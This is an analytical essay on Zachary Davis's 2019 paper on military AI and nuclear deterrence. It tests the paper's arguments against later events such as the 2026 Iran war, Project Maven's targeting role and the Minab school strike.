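# Zachary Davis's "Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield": deterrence, stability and strategic surprise

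## What the paper argues and where it came from

*Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, by Zachary Davis, surveys how military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) could affect nuclear deterrence, stability between nuclear powers, and the risk of strategic surprise. The Center for Global Security Research, a policy centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, published it in March 2019. The laboratory designs nuclear weapons for the US government. The survey is seventeen pages long, excluding notes, and its stated aim is to set an agenda without going deeply into any one question. It reports no experiments and contains no narrative scenarios.

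Davis is a senior fellow at the centre and a research professor at the Naval Postgraduate School. He specialises in nuclear proliferation, with a focus on South Asia. He began his career at the Congressional Research Service and later worked for the State Department, congressional committees and the National Security Council. He also edited *The Proliferation Puzzle* (1993), a book on why nuclear weapons spread.

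### From two workshops to a journal article

The paper grew out of meetings that the Livermore centre held in 2018 with Technology for Global Security, a Californian non-governmental organisation now called the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). According to IST's *AI and International Security*, the organisation had been looking into the subject since 2017 and found much of the analysis available to decision makers almost superficial. It compared the field to nuclear strategy in the late 1940s and 1950s, when RAND and others were only starting to work out the implications of the new weapons.

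Academics, research scientists, venture capitalists and people from industry and civil society attended the first joint meeting on 29 June 2018. They agreed that AI was not "ready for primetime" in war, according to Technology for Global Security's *Roundtable Discussion* (2018). A system that did well at one task could fail badly when the task changed slightly, which was a risk in an uncontrolled setting like a war zone. Training also required many examples in which people had matched an input to the right output, and the participants doubted that anyone could break high-level military judgement down into such pairs. They still worried that AI would make attacking easier than defending, which would favour whoever struck first.

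A workshop followed on 20 and 21 September. Its central question was whether the US government should adjust its approach to nuclear deterrence in view of AI. *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) summarises the discussion, and *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (Loss, 2018) contains the reading list, several items of which also appear in Davis's notes.

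On 13 February 2019 the two organisations issued a joint report, IST's *AI and the Military*, under their own names. IST's summary opens with nearly the same sentence as Davis's March paper and contains many of the same questions. The revised version of Davis's paper, *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, came out on 4 October 2019 in *PRISM*, the National Defense University's journal of complex operations. Its subtitle, "Implications for Deterrence and Surprise", omits the word "Stability", which was in the March subtitle. The author's note credits the joint report but does not mention the March paper.

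Davis's *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* appeared in PRISM volume 8, number 2, although its web page gives the issue as number 3. The PDF carries the heading "PRISM 8, No. 2" and starts at page 114, where the contents page of the complete issue, PRISM (2019), also lists the article. Number 3 came out three months after the article, as NDU Press' *PRISM Vol. 8, No. 3 (January 2020)* (2020) shows.

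### Deterrence and two kinds of instability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the opponent that it would lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked, which Davis also calls assured retaliation. States protect this ability by putting nuclear missiles on submarines and trucks, which are hard for an enemy to find. When both sides have this ability, each can destroy the other even after being hit. This mutual vulnerability is the basis of mutually assured destruction. A disarming first strike, meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used, would end mutual vulnerability if it worked, and even the belief that it might work can weaken deterrence.

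Strategic stability is the wider term. Gasser and colleagues explain that Cold War thinkers called a relationship stable if neither side felt pressed to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict and neither thought the other likely to gain a first-strike advantage by modernising its forces. This definition dates from a time of two blocs, and workshop participants could not agree on how well it suits a world with several nuclear powers and with rivalry in space and cyberspace. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a later scholarly roundtable, raises the same doubt. It adds that new technologies may affect leaders' psychology in a crisis, while the classic theory assumes that leaders are rational.

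The workshop participants thought AI fit the old framework in two ways. Arms-race instability arises when each side worries about what the other may be gaining from AI, feels compelled to compete, and so confirms the other's worry. This can happen even if no one has a weapon that works, and the participants thought it was already happening. Crisis instability, the longer-term problem, arises when one side has gained a real advantage and can use it in a confrontation to make the other choose between escalating and losing.

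Participants disagreed about how seriously to take either. Some said that an AI arms race had already begun, and that it was dramatically different from a nuclear one. Others thought the consequences for international security were exaggerated. They argued that the data were unreliable, the networks made too many mistakes, each algorithm performed well only within a small range of problems, and operators could not trace how an input had led to an output. They therefore considered lethal uses premature. Gasser and colleagues note that other countries might hold back less than the United States, so the two positions are compatible. A government can race to deploy a technology that does not work very well, and that may be worse than racing to deploy one that does. Davis in effect adopted parts of both positions, since he writes that an AI arms race is under way and also thinks AI makes mistakes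 too often to be trusted with strategic decisions.

### What Davis takes AI to be, and how he sorts its uses

Davis describes most current AI as pattern-recognition software. Data scientists train a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units, to associate certain patterns in data with the results they want. The network can then search collections far too large for people to read. Davis compares this to finding needles in haystacks, "as long as you know what you are looking for." That is a serious limitation in a paper about surprise, because the threats that surprise governments are often ones nobody had thought to look for.

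Davis distinguishes narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from general AI, which would reproduce the functions of the human brain. He reports that most experts thought general AI was a long way off. His whole survey is based on AI systems as they were in 2018, before general-purpose language models came into wide use.

Davis sees AI in science and business as an enabling technology that makes existing data-heavy systems work better, not as a revolution in its own right. Gasser and colleagues ended their summary with a similar judgement but did not limit it to civilian uses. Davis is less consistent about war. He writes that autonomous vehicles and robotics are "poised to revolutionize warfare", and a few pages later that AI is not giving anyone a decisive one-sided advantage. Both could be true if every large power goes through the same revolution at about the same time, and his hopes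 for stability depend on something like that.

Davis sets aside logistics, planning, transport and similar work, where the armed forces already used AI much as companies do. He divides the remaining uses by how far their effects reach. Operational uses change how general-purpose forces fight, and therefore how credible conventional deterrence is. Strategic uses can also influence political decisions about the scale of a war and whether to escalate it.

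At the operational level he places three kinds of use:

- Autonomous vehicles on land, at sea and in the air, including swarms of drones that might one day adjust to enemy manoeuvres by themselves.
- Simulation and wargaming, from modelling nuclear effects, which lets scientists confirm that old warheads are reliable without test explosions, to games in which players vary weapons, allies and interventions.
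- Intelligence analysis. A Livermore project, for example, used neural networks to search text, images and video for signs that a state was pursuing nuclear weapons.

The strategic level, in the March version, has four:

- Integrated intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which draws data from satellites, drones and other sensors into one picture. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to apply AI to surveillance data, is his main example.
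- Precision targeting of strategic assets such as aircraft carriers, mobile missiles and nuclear weapons.
- Missile defence, where AI could help to detect and track incoming missiles and tell warheads from decoys.
- Cyber operations, where he expects attackers and defenders to gain equally.

Davis admits that the levels are not sharply separated. A Defense Science Board study had found integrated battle-management systems well suited to locating missile batteries in the field. Such batteries are a main part of Russian and Chinese anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the missiles, sensors and defences meant to keep US forces out of a region. Davis says that enough tactical improvements of this sort could together have a strategic effect.

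### Four conclusions

Davis's most fundamental conclusion, by his own account, is that AI could increase the perceived risk of surprise attack, because better surveillance and better defences together make a disarming first strike look more feasible. He does not think any sane government would find the odds attractive, but he argues that the threatened side cannot count on this and will take countermeasures.

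Davis expects AI to have a mixed effect on regional stability in Asia and Europe within five to ten years (2024 to 2029), but nearly everything he writes under that heading is favourable. The United States and its allies gain ways to overcome A2/AD and build the systems together, and the US promise to defend its allies becomes more believable, which gives rivals less reason to take risks. He leaves the unfavourable half to the last page, where he warns that Russia or China might use nuclear weapons to stop a war if it faced a humiliating conventional defeat. He does not bring the two passages together, though they conflict. The better AI works against A2/AD, the more it strengthens deterrence before a war, but the more pressure it also puts on the losing side once a war has started.

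Davis also argues that competition could be stabilising under certain conditions. He expects any lead to be short, because allies, adversaries and rising powers are all adopting the same technology, and he says a rivalry that preserves the balance of power can keep the peace. But eventual parity does not remove the danger in the years before it, when one side may be ahead or may only seem to be. Davis himself says that the mere perception of an imbalance favouring a first strike can lead to miscalculation and arms racing. The argument also assumes that AI helps each side protect its own retaliatory forces at least as much as it helps each side find the other's.

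That leaves unintended consequences. Davis concedes that forecasting technology is risky, and offers a list of eight possibilities that could have major strategic effects. Each is a statement of one to three sentences, with no probability attached and no story of how events would unfold. In brief:

1. Corrupted or faulty data lead AI systems to identify and strike the wrong targets.
2. AI errs too often for decisions that bear on strategic stability, and a misreading sets off escalation or retaliation.
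3. An AI-assisted cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) leaves the victim feeling that it must use its weapons or lose them.
4. Fake news and deepfakes distort what the public and its leaders believe, and prompt escalation.
5. Fighting moves so fast that diplomats have no time to stop it, even if the AI works perfectly.
6. AI systems interact with friendly or foreign ones in unpredictable ways that misrepresent human intentions.
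7. AI converges with other technologies, such as quantum computing or electromagnetic pulse, and garbles instructions to weapons.
8. AI helps a state to track submarines and other strategic assets, which puts assured retaliation in doubt and pushes the other side towards launching on warning, that is, firing before the incoming missiles land.

The seventh is too vague to test. Davis doesn't explain how a quantum computer or an electromagnetic pulse would combine with AI to confuse an order, and the outcome he gives, a strike on the wrong target, is also the outcome of the first and the sixth. If such a strike happened, an investigator could not use Davis's description to tell this cause from the other two. The remaining seven are specific enough to compare with events, though some more than others. The fifth, unlike most of the list, requires no malfunction, so more reliable software would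 not remove it.

### What changed between March and October

Most of the revisions for *PRISM* change headings and order, but some alter the claims. Davis now defines "strategic", which the March text left to context, as "extraordinarily consequential actions capable of causing a shift in the balance of power." In a note, he adds that strategic surprise is the failure to give decision makers adequate warning of such threats. Under this demanding definition, a strike on the wrong building is a strategic surprise only if it sets off something much larger, while the ability to track submarines would qualify on its own.

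Project Maven and the passage on finding missile batteries move from the strategic level to the operational one. The strategic section keeps material closer to the nuclear problem, namely AI that can locate and target strategic assets. The move suits Maven's first task, which was to help find Islamic State fighters. It fits the general argument less well, because software that sorts drone footage for a local campaign and software that searches for mobile missiles do much the same thing with different images.

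In March Davis called AI-assisted simulation and gaming unlikely to undermine stability. In October he added an exception for cases where the results have a bad influence on decisions. He also softened his claim about errors. He first wrote that the frequency of AI's mistakes "is untenable" for decisions affecting strategic stability, then in the journal that it "could be untenable". He changed his description of the reactions that might follow from "catastrophic" to "highly undesirable". Neither version gives an error rate or a tolerable limit, so the softer wording fits the evidence better.

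The October *PRISM* version also drops two reassurances. The March paper says that decisions of war and peace "cannot, and will not" be left to predictive analytics. The *PRISM* version keeps only "cannot", so it still judges the technology unfit for such decisions but no longer predicts that governments will not leave them to it. Near its end, the March paper also says that advances in AI would not undermine recent changes in the US deterrence posture, at least in the near term, with a reference to the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. The *PRISM* version omits this sentence. Davis doesn't explain the cut. He may have changed his mind, or an editor may have needed the space.

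## Could AI make a disarming nuclear strike possible?

In Davis's account of a surprise attack, AI-assisted surveillance finds mobile weapons, precise weapons destroy most of them before they can fire, and missile defences stop the few that the victim launches in reply. The combination worries Davis because defences that would fail against a full attack might cope with the few weapons that survive a first strike.

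Fear of a disarming strike can do harm even if nobody attacks. A state that believes its weapons are exposed will react, and Davis calls this a classic security dilemma, in which one state's search for safety makes another feel less safe and provokes a reply. Some replies, such as moving missiles into deeper tunnels, threaten nobody more than before. Adopting a policy of launch on warning is much worse, because a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. Davis mentions both kinds of reaction but doesn't say which is more likely.

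Much of this argument is older than Davis's paper. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better accuracy and sensors were making nuclear forces everywhere easier to destroy. They estimated that the chance of one American land-based missile destroying a hardened silo rose from 54% in 1985 to 74% in 2017, and that the chance for a submarine-launched missile rose from 9% to 80%. Davis cites them when he writes that improved odds of a disarming strike could change how states weigh risk. On the role of AI, he cites Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, whose *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) drew on workshops with AI and nuclear specialists. Geist and Lohn thought that AI could undermine deterrence by 2040, and that a rival's tracking system might do so merely because people believed it worked.

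Davis's main evidence that belief is enough comes from Russia. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin announced a set of new weapons and said that no existing or future missile defence could stop them. Davis reads the speech as an effort to preserve mutual vulnerability against American strike and defence systems. American defences could not have stopped a large Russian attack in 2018, so if he is right, Russia was developing weapons to counter a capability the United States did not yet have. But Putin was speaking two weeks before an election and also had reasons of prestige to show off new missiles, so we can't tell from the speech how much of the programme came from fear.

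### Davis's limits on the argument

Davis uses Pearl Harbor to show that knowing an adversary's capabilities is not enough to predict an attack. In his account, the United States fully recognised in 1941 that Japan could launch a raid across the Pacific, but misjudged how much risk Tokyo would accept. This gives the Americans too much credit, since many of them thought the harbour too shallow for torpedoes dropped from aircraft. He concludes that AI does not override political judgement, unless someone uses it to manipulate public opinion and distorts that judgement too.

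Davis argues that slightly better odds of destroying all but a few enemy weapons, and of shooting down the rest, would still leave a leader facing catastrophe, with no idea what would come afterwards. He adds that rivals would harden and camouflage their forces. These are good reasons not to strike, but the Pearl Harbor example weakens the first. Japan's leaders also knew that the odds in a long war were poor, but they attacked because they thought waiting would be worse. A government that expects to be struck tomorrow could reason the same way.

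### How many weapons would survive

A small calculation shows how good an attacker would have to be. It is an illustration and does not come from Davis. Suppose that the victim has N weapons and launches every one that survives. Let f be the chance that the attacker finds a given weapon, k the chance of destroying it once found, and d the chance of intercepting a survivor in flight. Then:

Expected arriving weapons = N(1 − fk)(1 − d)

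With 100 weapons, f and k both at 0.9 and d at 0.5, the attacker destroys 81 weapons, and about 9.5 of the 19 survivors arrive. AI mostly affects f, and even a perfect search (f = 1) would leave ten survivors if k stayed at 0.9.

Averages also make an attack look more promising than it is, because the attacker cares about the chance of destroying every weapon. If each of 100 weapons has a 0.99 probability of being destroyed, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a probability of about 0.999 for each weapon, which no intelligence service could honestly promise a president. But the target country plans for the worst case, and might already find 37% alarming.

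The formula also overstates the attacker's chances because it treats finding a weapon and hitting it as separate steps. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that knowing where a mobile launcher is at one moment is not enough. The attacker must track all the launchers at once across a large country, pass their positions to the striking forces, and hit them before they move. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight lands. Continuous tracking and weapons that change course in flight would reduce the problem, but every step would have to work against an opponent trying to hide.

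### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of a nuclear power's strategic force with small drones. Its security service, the SBU, had smuggled 117 of them into Russia in trucks and launched them near air bases as far away as Siberia. The SBU said it hit 41 aircraft, or 34% of the cruise-missile carriers at Russia's main bases. Two US officials told Reuters that up to 20 aircraft were hit and about 10 destroyed. Russia had roughly 120 long-range bombers, so by the US officials' count it lost less than a tenth of them.

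AI played a supporting role. According to the SBU, human operators flew the drones, and when some lost their signal, software took over and followed a planned route. Ukrainian accounts also describe training the software to recognise weak points on Soviet-era bombers in a museum. The attackers did not need AI to find the bombers, which stood in the open at well-known airfields where commercial satellites could photograph them. In the formula, f was already close to 1, and AI may have raised k somewhat.

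The attack therefore provides little evidence about whether AI can find hidden weapons. It shows that a country without nuclear weapons can destroy strategic aircraft cheaply and by surprise, after about eighteen months of preparation that Russian intelligence missed. It did not come close to disarming Russia, which keeps most of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles and submarines. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use after attacks on critical sites that would disrupt its nuclear response. But Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones, and moved some of its bombers to more distant bases. That was the milder sort of countermeasure, although a state that relied only on bombers might have chosen differently.

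### The hunt for Iran's launchers

Iran's missile launchers are a harder test because they move and hide much as other countries' nuclear missile launchers do. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but the United States and Israel had strong reasons to destroy its launchers when they went to war with it on 28 February 2026, and they soon had aircraft over the country.

After more than a month of bombing, US intelligence estimated that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, according to Ynetnews' *US intelligence*. Israeli officials thought that about 25% were operational, not counting buried launchers. In May, with a ceasefire in force, the American estimates rose. One US official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Iran still had about 75% of its prewar mobile launchers. Days later, *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026),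 a New York Times report on classified assessments, put the figure at about 70%. Iran had meanwhile regained access to roughly 90% of its underground missile sites. The higher estimates probably reflect both launchers that Iran had dug out and earlier estimates that overstated the damage.

A survival rate of 70% means that fk was about 0.3. At that rate, 70 of the 100 weapons in the example would survive instead of 19. The low fk seems to have been due more to k than to f. American planners knew where many of the underground sites were, but they had few bunker-busting bombs, a shortage that better software would not have fixed, and they wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that they often chose to seal the entrances instead, with mixed results.

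A nuclear attacker would not face this shortage, since a nuclear warhead can wreck a tunnel that a conventional bomb only blocks. The Iranian figure therefore understates what a nuclear first strike could do to fixed sites. But the Americans and Israelis could come back day after day to look for what they had missed, while a disarming strike has to work almost at once. Sealing a tunnel for a week isn't enough, because a country that digs its missiles out later can still retaliate.

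The best-documented AI in the hunt for launchers worked too late for a first strike. Israel's air force used a system called Tashan to identify launchers immediately after they fired, so that aircraft could destroy them, according to Ynetnews. This is useful in a long conventional war, where a launcher will fire again, but in a nuclear war the first missile would already be on its way. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to American officials, the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned that it was unclear exactly how, and how far, the Americans were using it. Nobody has published a count of launchers that AI found and people would have missed.

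The political side of the episode is more troubling for deterrence. In early May President Trump said publicly that Iran had "probably 18, 19 percent" of its missiles left, while a US official put the figure at about 70%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Trump may have known better. But if a leader sincerely made an error that large about a nuclear opponent, a strike could look almost safe even though most of the opponent's weapons would survive it. By November, the US estimate was 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of the prewar stock, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Hebrew by Ynet (Ben Ari, 2026). Officials said the exact number was hard to track, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, even after months of war and close surveillance.

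### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find, and the last item on Davis's list of possible surprises concerns losing that protection. A breakthrough in tracking them would also invalidate the 37% calculation, which treats each weapon's fate as independent, because weapons on the same submarine are lost together. If the 100 weapons were split evenly among five submarines and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking each submarine, one weapon would still survive on average, but the chance that none survived would rise from 37% to about 95%.

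The chances of finding each submarine are also correlated. A new sensor or a better way of reading old sensor data would expose all of them at once, and if it failed, it might fail against all of them. An attacker would be relying almost entirely on a single method that it could hardly test in full before the attack. The victim might not learn that the method existed.

Horowitz describes how such a method could work and why it probably won't soon. Sensors placed in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could warn of submarines going through. AI could choose where to search and pick out faint patterns, and a US Navy research effort called Task Force Ocean sought to collect ocean data and train software to outperform people at tracking. But underwater drones would have to be quiet and stay out for long periods, and their small size limits their power and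 equipment. Communication under water is also hard, and an attacker needs to know a submarine's current position. Even tracking British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would require a very large number of sensors and advances in batteries and miniature electronics.

This argument rests on engineering reasoning rather than measurements, and navies keep their results secret. Horowitz himself says that faster progress in AI and related technologies would increase the risk. The argument is still useful for deciding which advances to watch. Advances in AI software alone will not power a drone for months on the seabed, though they could help engineers design a better battery.

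### Golden Dome

Part of the argument concerns missile defence, for which the United States now has a large programme. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for a shield against missiles from every kind of adversary, including Russia and China. Plans for the system, known as Golden Dome, have since narrowed. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it was prioritising a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a first stage that connects existing systems by 2028 and a second that adds new technologies by 2035.

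Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would carry out the whole order, but Guetlein says the office priced a different design. The most ambitious component is a fleet of armed satellites that would hit missiles soon after launch. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027. According to Defense One's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026), physicists have said that stopping a handful of missiles at any hour would take thousands or even tens of thousands of satellites. Guetlein has told Congress the satellites will not go into production if they cannot be made affordable.

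Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. The Pentagon sought nearly all of the programme's 2027 request through a special budget procedure that Congress was reluctant to use again. In November, Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget process and demanded an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). AI of the kind Davis describes would be most useful in the programme's command-and-control software. The deputy director said this software had done very well in several tests, but the programme has released few specifics.

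Even a modest missile defence matters to Davis's argument, because d rises as fewer missiles come in. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles. Firing four at each warhead, it could engage eleven. That is a tiny fraction of Russia's full force of well over a thousand strategic warheads, but more than half of the 19 surviving missiles in the example, if each carried one warhead. Whatever Washington intends, a defence built for North Korea can therefore look to Beijing like a way to stop the missiles that survive a US first strike. How alarming it looks depends on how many Chinese missiles could survive, which in turn depends on the survival of China's submarines and launchers.

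### Whether competition restores the balance

Competition can steady deterrence, as Davis hopes, only if methods of hiding nuclear forces improve at least as fast as methods of finding them. Otherwise even parity is dangerous, because if each side can disarm the other by striking first, both have a strong reason to do so.

Efforts to hide missiles may keep pace with efforts to find them. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises a later argument by Geist, one of the two RAND researchers whom Davis cites, that AI could make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". A state could use AI to design decoys and false signals to mislead the software that searches for its missiles. Iran's tunnels show that building underground also still works. Neither hiding nor finding has an assured lead, and a state may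 not know that it is falling behind.

Horowitz argues that a nuclear power confident in its second-strike capability has little need to risk using AI in early warning or launch procedures, because it has time to wait. A state that fears losing its weapons, or losing a war before its leaders can make a decision, has more reason, he says, to accept unreliable automation for the sake of speed. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States, which committed in its 2022 nuclear policy to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use.

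Combined with Davis's argument, this implies that better American tracking reduces a rival's confidence, which leads the rival to automate more of its response and raises the risk of an accidental launch for everyone, including the United States. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest early in a technology's life, when people trust it more than it deserves, and he admits that there is hardly any evidence yet on how states will behave. Russia is an awkward case for him because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet has shown the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo. He plausibly attributes this to Russia's sense of conventional inferiority, but if a state with a large and varied arsenal can still lack confidence, outsiders will have trouble measuring confidence in advance.

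### Striking to stop a rival's AI

AI might also prompt a strike without helping anyone locate missiles. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider a state that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. If only one state had it, that state might gain a decisive advantage and escape the threat of retaliation. A rival that saw this coming would have a reason to act first, whereas in Davis's argument the side with better AI is the one tempted to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage one another's projects by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter states from racing for dominance, and call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutually assured destruction.

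Lonergan doubts that such deterrence would work. A state cannot make a clear threat against something it cannot yet describe, and it cannot reliably tell when a rival is nearing the crucial point. If everyone expects superintelligence to bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be large enough to deter states from pursuing it. The argument for deterrence also assumes that it would be obvious when a state had succeeded, and that its armed forces could quickly use the result. Lonergan thinks governments would do better to deter particular military uses of AI, though she allows threats to data centres, energy supplies and access to chips might have some effect on development.

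Her objections weaken the hope that deterrence will work more than they weaken the fear of attack. If nobody can tell how close a rival is to success, threats will restrain it poorly, and a frightened government may bomb a project that was years from success or do nothing until it is too late. This uncertainty gives governments a reason to talk about what they are building, though neither side of this debate has shown how to verify it.

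Davis did not consider this route because he set general AI aside as distant. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to be about forty-five years before a machine could do mathematical research by itself. By late 2026, general-purpose models had proved famous conjectures, with varying amounts of human guidance, and could finish software work that takes a skilled person days. They still fall short of the full range of human abilities, but nuclear planners can no longer safely assume that general AI is a long way off.

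## Project Maven in the 2026 Iran war

Project Maven began with the hunt for Islamic State fighters, but Davis thought in 2019 that its implications were "vast". A force that could interpret all its sensor data in real time would strike faster and from farther away than its opponent.

Davis also gave several warnings, most of which the war with Iran later tested. Two of them, about bad data and unpredictable interactions between AI systems, are on his list of possible surprises. He wrote that neural networks are hard to inspect, so the people relying on them might not notice outdated or corrupted data. The armed forces also had no common way to connect the scores of AI systems they were buying, and people from many agencies, with different ranks and clearances, would have to coordinate at great speed. Software that was right 90% of the time could still mislead commanders and endanger soldiers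 and civilians.

### From drone footage to proposed targets

Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner on Maven. It withdrew in 2018 after protests about its part in AI targeting, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, replaced it. The software had already reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war. Shabibi takes much of this history from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

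Maven consists of image recognition software and a shared display. Contractors trained the software on huge numbers of images and videos from drones and other sensors until it could pick out people and vehicles in new footage. The display, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines these detections with radar, satellite and written reports. It then proposes targets and ways to strike them, and a person decides. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that once an operator approves a target, the system can automatically link the sensor that found it to the weapon that will hit it. In trials, soldiers approved targets on a phone or tablet. By 2026 the system also contained Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to The Decoder.

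In an early case involving Maven, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in 2019. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but image recognition could not identify who was inside.

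Maven also misidentified many objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of all targets because the rest are camouflaged, a countermeasure Davis had in mind. The Pentagon figures are too old to show how well Maven worked in 2026. They also measure only object recognition, and a commander can choose the wrong target even when the software identifies every object correctly.

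The Pentagon has nevertheless made Maven one of its main systems. A senior official said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a "program of record", a formal status meant to secure long-term funding. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

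### One system in place of many

Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" military systems for analysing data. This partly addresses Davis's doubt that the armed forces could soon make their systems work together. He expected full integration to take years, and this partial integration took about seven.

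But Davis was asking for more than a common tool for analysts. He wanted sensors, weapons and communications from different services and allies to work together to warn national leaders of an attack. Choosing targets for a campaign one's own side has planned is easier than giving such a warning, because the planners know when the campaign will start and where to look. According to Harper, Stanley himself said in September that the Pentagon was not good at understanding its entire data architecture or at tying in its supply chains. It is also unclear from the number of systems replaced how many remain outside, but at least one did, and it held a note about a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

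### Thirteen thousand targets

The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, with Maven's help, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They had hit 13,000 after one month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Stanley gives the same number for 38 days, so the daily average was between about 340 and 430, well below the first day's total.

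It is less clear how much of this was AI's work. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the military's AI was mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets, and many of Iran's bases had been on file for years. For those bases, "suggesting" a target may mean little more than moving it up an existing list and matching it with a weapon, which saves a great deal of staff time but doesn't identify a new target.

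The campaign did not settle the war. In late November Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. Stanley admitted at the September conference that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last, and asked whether its supply chains could support months or years of fighting.

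This is weak evidence against the software, because bombing alone often failed to defeat governments before militaries had AI. It is a more serious problem for Davis's hope that AI would help the United States overcome A2/AD. Iran is far weaker than Russia or China, and after 13,000 strikes it could still keep most tankers out of a narrow strait next to its coast.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike was the deadliest reported of the war, according to Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Klare puts it at over 170 and Defense One (2026)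 at 175.

Torpey's article summarises an investigation that Bloomberg published on 18 September, based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is a longer summary. It is a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, but other outlets had already reported several of the main facts.

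The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed it as such. By 2017, walls and separate entrances separated it from the neighbouring base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that seven years later, officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

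According to Erfan's summary, the order for an extensive attack came in the last days of February, and Maven helped staff finish vetting in minutes that used to take hours. Some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent entries, but it did not flag this one. The Pentagon had cut about 90% of the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

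Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If Bloomberg's sources are right instead, people trusted a safeguard that did not exist. Both accounts could be partly right, since software might mark a record as old without detecting that newer images contradict it. The Pentagon's report could settle the matter, but it remains unpublished, although officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months.

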